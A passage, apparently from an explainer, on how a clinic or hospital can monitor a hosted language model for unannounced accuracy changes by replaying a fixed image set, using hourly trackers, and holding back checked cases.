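| 76% | 68% | Both |

The last row uses the same figures as the earlier decomposition example, but here the model got worse instead of the relation changing. By replaying the set, the clinic attributes 8 of the 16 lost points to the model and the remaining 8 to the new mix. It can calculate the split in the other order only if the provider still offers the old model.

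Replaying the same images also measures a change in accuracy more precisely than testing new ones. Suppose 18 answers in a set of 200 images later go from right to wrong and 2 from wrong to right. The net loss of 16 correct answers is 3.6 times the standard deviation expected if changes in both directions were equally likely. With two unrelated samples of 200, the same 8-point drop would be only about twice its standard error. Language models don't always give the same answer twice, so the clinic should first run the set twice on the same day to see how many answers change by chance.

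It makes sense to combine the methods by running a tracker every hour, for a few dollars a year, and replaying the full set when the tracker raises an alarm. The hospital should also replay the set on a schedule, because the trackers check only the first token of a reply and could miss changes such as long answers getting shorter.

The answers in the fixed set need updating as medical knowledge changes, or a model that gives the newest advice could be marked wrong. Providers may also train on their customers' prompts, so a new version could do better on the replayed cases than on fresh ones. To guard against this, a hospital can hold back some of the checked cases and send them only when a result looks doubtful. A hospital that can't accept unannounced changes could run an open-weight model on its own computers, where the model changes only when the hospital replaces it.
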